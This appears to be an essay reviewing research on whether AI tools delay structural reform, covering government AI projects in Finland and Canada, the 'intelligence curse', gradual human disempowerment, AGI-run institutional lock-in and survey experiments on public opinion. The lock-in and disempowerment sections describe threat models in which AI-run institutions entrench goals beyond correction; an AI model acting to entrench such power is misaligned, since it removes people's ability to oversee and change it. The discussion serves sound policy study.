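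In *AI in government*, written for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Lewis (2026) argues that AI cannot substitute for structural reform and may only produce "faster inefficiency". Her example is the retirement files of American civil servants, which the government keeps on paper underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Suppose that finding and moving a file takes fifty days and reading it takes ten. An AI tool that cuts the reading to one day reduces the total from sixty days to fifty-one. A better model could save at most one more day, because finding and moving the file would still take fifty.

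Lewis also explains why savings from technology often fail to reach the public. Agencies outsource most of their computing work, and budget rules frequently prevent them from keeping what they save. Many became dependent on one supplier when they moved to cloud computing. She wants agencies to define a problem first, then try AI on a small scale.

The two think tanks disagree less than their tone suggests, since both want AI together with institutional reform. Large and Wain would make AI the basis of a new model for the whole state, while Lewis would repair procurement, data and staffing first and use AI where it can help.

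Deepak Varuvel Dennison and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University argue that AI often treats the symptoms of a failing institution rather than the causes. *AI is not a magic wand and it won't fix your problems* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that the projects they describe brought meaningful improvements only where the surrounding human system already worked well. The places that most need AI as a stopgap are therefore the least able to benefit from it.

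Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that nothing fixes a social problem "alone", so the useful question is which kinds of support a system needs. The objection is fair, since Mexico's televised lessons, for example, needed electricity and a teacher in the room.

MacQuillan, a more radical critic, argues in *Public policymaking* that AI in policymaking hides structural problems and makes them worse. He would rather give power to people's councils and popular assemblies. He cites automated welfare systems that harmed thousands of people and says governments could have prevented the harm by listening to those people. But these failures don't prove that AI must hide structural problems. A program that found eligible families who had never claimed a benefit would expose a problem.

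New America, another American think tank, expects AI to expose needs that governments now overlook. Route Fifty's *AI Risks Creating a ‘Demand Machine’ for Governments, Report Warns* (2026) describes the think tank's argument that AI makes it easier to apply for benefits, report potholes and complain, so requests will rise before governments become more efficient. The English chatbot that increased referrals to therapy fits this prediction. If the prediction holds more widely, AI could complement reform, because a council with twice as many recorded requests has a stronger case for a larger budget. But the council could also use another AI system to answer the requests without repairing the potholes. Counting completed repairs as well as answered messages would show which had happened.

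### A failing tool in Finland and a payroll system in Canada

Governments can also continue an AI project when the tool does not work. *AI innovation at the boundaries* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) followed a team in a Finnish public organisation for nearly a year and a half as it developed a generative AI tool to help specialists decide claims. The tool never became reliable enough to deliver its main benefits, but the project carried on.

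Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept it going. The most persuasive combination was the promise of faster decisions, less mental effort for employees and fairer treatment of citizens. Few people in a Nordic welfare agency would want to argue against all three. When the tool performed badly, the team treated the failure as a lesson, and attention moved from the tool's faults to how people wrote prompts, formatted documents and organised their work.

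The team also expected better language models to solve the problem, and was wrong several times. In late 2026 models improve every few months, which makes this hope harder to dismiss and a project even harder to stop. An agency could deal with this by deciding in advance what error rate would end the trial and on what date. The study covers one organisation and does not identify a reform that the tool displaced, but it does document how a project can use up staff time and attention for months while nobody seriously considers a pause.

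Canada's federal payroll shows how much a failed system can cost once a government depends on it. Phoenix was supposed to automate pay for hundreds of thousands of public servants and save $70 million a year. Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart write in Policy Options that the government has spent $4.34 billion trying to fix it, or about 62 years of the promised savings. Before the launch in 2016, the government had let go many of the pay advisers who knew how to handle complicated cases. Phoenix was ordinary software, so we can't use its errors to predict how often AI will make mistakes, but the loss of experienced staff would be just as serious if an AI system failed.

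Canada plans to cut 28,000 federal jobs by 2029 while deploying AI "at scale". Tusikov and Haggart argue that checking AI's work takes skilled people with enough time, and that people lose those skills as they rely on the tools. They also describe Quebec's 2025 overhaul of social assistance, which uses algorithms to help determine who qualifies. The overhaul replaced agents who followed a client's case from beginning to end with officials in different regions who each handle part of it. In one case, staff wrongly told a man he was ineligible, and he killed himself. Tusikov and Haggart think the lack of an agent who knew his file made the mistake worse. The error came from staff and not directly from an algorithm, so the reorganisation may have done more harm than the software.

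The federal government wants to save $60 billion over several years and might have cut the same jobs without AI. But whether it cuts staff before or after testing the tools will matter a great deal. An office that keeps its staff until a tool has handled a full year of difficult cases can abandon the tool with little disruption. If the staff leave first, abandoning the tool will mean recruiting and training replacements while unpaid claims pile up.

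## What AI could rule out in the long run

None of the eight cases clearly shows foreclosure, in which a reform becomes practically impossible. Canada can still train new pay advisers, and Mexico could still hire specialist teachers. Some researchers think AI could foreclose reforms on a large scale, because powerful people would no longer depend on everyone else. Others expect ordinary politics to continue. The harm a fix does in the meantime depends on how long the reform can be postponed.

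### Reforms with and without a deadline

Suppose, for illustration, that a reform has a 5% chance of passing each year, and that a technological fix lowers that chance to 2%. The reform's chance of passing within twenty years then falls from 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) to 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

| Chance of passing each year | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
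| 5%, without the fix | 64% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2%, with the fix | 33% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

If reformers can keep trying for ever, they will almost certainly succeed with or without the fix. The fix raises the average wait from 20 years to 50, which is a serious loss for anyone who dies in the meantime, but it only delays the reform. If the chance to reform disappears after 20 years, the fix lowers the probability that the reform ever passes from 64% to 33%, which means it prevents about 31 out of 100 such reforms.

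Extending the deadline can make up for the fix's effect on the chance of reform. If the reform has a 2% chance of happening each year, moving the deadline from year 20 to year 50 raises its overall chance from 33% to 64%. Keeping the deadline at year 20 but withdrawing the fix after ten years would raise it to 51%.

A reform's chances rarely stay the same from year to year. It can be hopeless for decades and then become possible after a strike, a scandal or an election. An AI fix does the most harm if it weakens the reformers just before such a moment.

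### Why powerful people make concessions

The most widely discussed way for AI to close off reform is by removing leverage. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and employers grant votes, wages and welfare partly because they need people to work, fight and pay taxes, and partly because they fear revolt.
2. AI and robots that could do nearly all work, including policing and soldiering, would end most of that need and much of that fear.
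3. Rulers would then have less reason to grant new reforms or to keep old ones.
4. People would need leverage to win the reforms that could restore it, such as public ownership of AI companies, so they might never get it back.

There is good historical evidence that rulers make concessions under pressure. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites let poorer men vote because they feared revolution and needed to make a promise that people would believe. Suppose crowds threaten to storm a capital during a famine. The rich can offer to share their wealth, but the crowd knows that the offer will lapse once the danger has passed. If the poor get the vote, they can keep taxing the rich after the crowd disperses.

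This theory depends on people's ability to revolt, not on employers' need for workers. AI that did everyone's job would not by itself make revolution harder, but cheap surveillance and armed drones might.

The need for soldiers seems to have mattered as well. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they fought wars with mass armies. Politicians could argue that if the poor had to risk their lives, the rich should give up some of their money. A government that fought with drones would face less pressure to tax the rich.

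Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) gives a much older example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could have weapons made of it, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm many foot soldiers. Power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell. AI weapons might resemble bronze if only a few governments could afford them, or iron if they became as cheap as hobby drones.

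The powerful do not always become less generous when they need fewer workers. The mechanical cotton picker reduced southern planters' need for labor and so weakened their opposition to welfare, though a strong movement was also demanding it.

### The evidence from oil states

States that depend on oil revenue partly show what happens when a government does not need its people's taxes. Economists have found that countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse," in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI stop paying for people's education and health because it no longer brings a return. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund schools.

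They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's in those two countries, that would be a sign the curse had begun.

Some oil states have treated their people much better than others, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

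Eibl and Hertog think some oil-rich autocrats, including Oman's sultan, built welfare states because they feared revolt. Their explanation partly supports the leverage argument, because the sultan made concessions under pressure, but it also means that people can have leverage when the government hardly needs their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back such concessions later, and that AI would make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

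Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, and its living standards are among the highest in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. If AI works like oil, its effect on a country will depend heavily on the institutions already in place, and reforms that strengthen them would be worth more before AI replaces most labour than afterwards.

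But the evidence about oil is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments less democratic. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that two of the examples in *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, differ in too many other ways for a comparison to prove much.

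Oil eventually runs out, which gives a ruler a reason to educate people for other industries. AI keeps improving, so it may not give rulers that reason. But an AI model, unlike an oil field, can lose its value when a rival invents a better or cheaper one, so its owner may not collect the steady profits that would let them ignore everyone else.

### Gradual disempowerment

The intelligence curse leaves power with a small group of people. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone could lose power, even if no AI system rebels. People influence governments and companies directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because these organisations cannot function without them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence as it replaces human work and thought.

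The process would involve the economy, culture and the state at once. Companies that replace staff with AI might make higher profits and spend some of the money lobbying against limits on AI. Meanwhile, AI systems might produce most of what people read and watch, and some of it could present human decision-making as slow and unfair. Voters would then mind less when officials hand more decisions to AI. Each change would make the others easier, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be practically irreversible.

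The economist Tyler Cowen calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and why ownership of AI would not be widespread, given how cheaply people copy models such as China's DeepSeek. He points out that one person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against one person. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humans, and thinks checks and balances are more likely to last.

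But the argument does not depend on collusion. If a thousand companies each replace their staff to keep up with their rivals, workers lose leverage without anyone planning it. Cowen's point about ownership is a better reply. People who owned AI systems would still have an income and some influence even if nobody needed their labour.

Tom Davidson develops this reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other assets, so the income from AI would go to people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power to a small number of owners, executives and officials. But he doubts that these few would lose power too, as long as AI systems did what people wanted. He guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as an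 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful goals.

Davidson's reply is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives reformers little reassurance. A cleaner who wants a better pension is no better off because the people who can refuse it are human. Taxing AI requires a willing government, and the leverage argument gives reason to doubt there would be one. Income from property is also less secure than it sounds. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but if labour had no value, one unjust law could leave them with nothing.

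A related disagreement is whether people who formally hold power would still have it in practice. Officials collect British taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend the money. A president might likewise sign whatever the government's AI systems had drafted. The analogy has a weakness, since British kings lost their powers through open conflict with Parliament, which executed one king and drove out another.

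### Would people notice in time?

Davidson thinks a gradual loss of power would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. Petr Jedlička, a scholar at the Czech Academy of Sciences, goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objecting that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes things worse, such as lobbying by AI companies, but leave out feedback that would slow AI down, such as strikes, bans and new political parties.

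Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could alone set off a conflict. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Workers who expected to lose their leverage in ten years would have a strong reason to use it now. For instance, a dockers' union might strike over automation while ships still depended on its members. Such a conflict could lead to reform or repression.

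*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the leverage argument to recommend that governments tax the use of AI before most of their revenue comes from AI companies, because afterwards they would have less incentive to act for their citizens. The paper overstates the evidence when it claims that most people in countries such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. Its advice to act early is still sensible if there is a reasonable chance that the opportunity will be lost, because a government could repeal a tax that turned out to be a mistake but might be unable to recover from acting too late.

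Competition between countries makes early action harder. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that did not. Many governments could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum tax, but they would have to agree while each still wanted to attract the AI industry.

### Lock-in by AI-run institutions

A ruling group that no longer needed anyone's work could still lose power. Dictators die, their successors change course, and soldiers refuse orders. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to carry on his regime in Spain, but after Franco died in 1975, the new king helped replace it with a democracy.

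Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, could remove these sources of change. An institution run by AGI could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if it met several conditions:

- It has a detailed record of its goals and stores many digital copies, so that it can use intact copies to repair damaged ones.
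- Its AI systems reliably pursue those goals and apply them sensibly to new situations. It could keep an early version of the AI and consult it to check that later versions had not drifted.
- It has enough economic and military power that no outsider can overthrow it, and enough spare equipment to survive disasters.

If Franco had been able to leave Spain to such an institution, the dictatorship would have outlasted him. If the same technology enforced a good reform, such as a guaranteed income, that reform would be just as hard to abolish.

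In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly that choices made this century could shape the very long run even if nobody achieves a perfect lock-in. His reasons include AI-run institutions, rulers who live far longer than people do now, technology for choosing the values of the next generation, and conditions that make it easier to defend territory than to conquer it, especially in space. Several powers could each keep what they held when such technology arrived, so the effect does not require a single world government.

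These arguments are about what would be possible, and no historical case tests them. An institution could not secure itself this way today, because AI systems do not pursue goals reliably enough and no government or company has the necessary power. A rival could also develop better AI before the institution was secure, and rivals have often overtaken one another in recent years.

Even a lock-in that lasted only decades would matter for reform. A government that used AI to watch its opponents and replace disloyal officials might survive fifty years longer than it otherwise would. People who were thirty when the lock-in began might never see the reforms they wanted.

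### Reasons to expect reform to stay possible

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change society a great deal, but more slowly than the technology advances. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that AI's effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations adapt. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing fast and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

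If they are right, people will keep much of their leverage for longer. A hospital may have software that can diagnose most illnesses, but changing its procedures, its insurance and the law on who is responsible for mistakes could still take years. In the invented example, moving the deadline from year 20 to year 50 nearly doubled the reform's chances. A slow transition would still do little good if reformers spent the extra years waiting.

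An essay on AI as a social technology from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University questions whether AI will bring a sudden break with the past. It compares AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all organise large numbers of people by simplifying information about them. A price, for example, sums up supply and demand in one number, and a census summarises millions of people in a table. Large language models similarly condense huge collections of text into something people can use. On this view, AI will relieve some old problems, worsen others and create new ones.

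Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies gives some reason for hope, because people have reformed both even when they seemed overwhelming. Factory laws, unions and wider voting rights all came after the Industrial Revolution had begun. But those reformers had leverage because factories needed workers. The essay's account of institutions would better answer the leverage argument if it explained how reform would work once AI could do most jobs. Its description of language models as only loosely approximating human reasoning also looks dated at the end of 2026.

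A more hopeful argument is that AI could make societies rich enough to afford reforms that now seem too expensive. Drago and Laine partly agree. They note that most societies before industrialisation were so poor that serious help for the poor would have bankrupted them, and they expect AI to greatly increase wealth and advance technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the optimistic view that AI would make existing goods and services much cheaper. It adds that the effect on the labour market is unclear, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that demand for human labour will disappear.

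Suppose better care for old people would take 10% of a government's budget. If AI doubled the budget and the cost of care stayed the same, that share would fall to 5%. But carers' wages usually rise with everyone else's, which would use up some of the gain. If AI left many people looking for work, carers might be easier to hire, but fewer people would pay income tax. So growth would probably make the reform more affordable, but not cut its share of the budget all the way to 5%.

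Affordability is only part of the problem, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but only Oman spent much of it on keeping children alive. Greater wealth makes reform easier for a government that already wants it or is under pressure to act.

### Does AI make people demand reform?

If Jedlička is right that people will push back, public demand for reform should grow as AI spreads. Several experiments have tested whether learning about AI or using it changes what people want from government.

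The largest study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictional politician. Among those who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign an online petition on the subject.

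| Message | Change in the share who wanted politicians to intervene | Change in the share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

People who heard the optimistic message, that technology would create jobs, saw slightly less need for government action, as critics of technological fixes would predict. The pessimistic message raised demand for action but did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and only about 3% of participants signed a real one. Battiston and colleagues think results like these help explain why parties avoid the issue. A politician who talks about AI may shift opinions without gaining active supporters.

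None of the effects on policy preferences was still detectable in a follow-up survey about two months later. This is unsurprising after a single short text, and a campaign lasting years might have more effect.

Using AI seems to change opinions in a more complicated way. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they gave everyone three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

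People in the ChatGPT group were no more afraid of losing their own jobs. They were more positive about AI and less likely to want the government to limit it, but they also supported government retraining more and described themselves as more left-wing. Weaker evidence suggests that they favoured more help for the unemployed. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about others. If this pattern holds more widely, AI could weaken support for rules on AI while strengthening support for some kinds of welfare.

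Warnings that AI will arrive soon have had little effect on public opinion. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read forecasts that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read none. Support for retraining and a universal basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable.

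An earlier experiment suggests why news of automation does not produce more anger. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 Americans read about a food company laying off a fifth of its workers. Some were told that machines would replace the workers, and others were given no reason for the layoffs. Learning about the machines did not increase support for government action, and it made people more likely to think the company was justified. They worried more about American jobs in general but did not think their own jobs were at greater risk.

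Nearly three-quarters of those who read no explanation for the layoffs already supported retraining and financial help for displaced workers. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Together, these results suggest that reformers mainly lack people who care enough to organise, vote on the issue or strike, rather than public approval.

Losing a job may change people more than reading about job losses. In *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), International Business Times reported that in the third quarter, employee pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from the country's production. The share was on course to be below half for all of 2026.

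Workers' share of income can fall even when their pay rises. If total income grows from 100 to 110 and pay grows from 50 to 54, the share drops from 50% to 49%. It is also unclear from the figure how much of the change is due to AI. The change is small and in the direction the leverage argument predicts, and employers still need workers enough to pay them almost half of all income. The four experiments took place between 2022 and 2024, before the share fell and when AI could do much less of people's work, so they are a poor guide to how voters would react if large numbers of them lost their jobs to AI.
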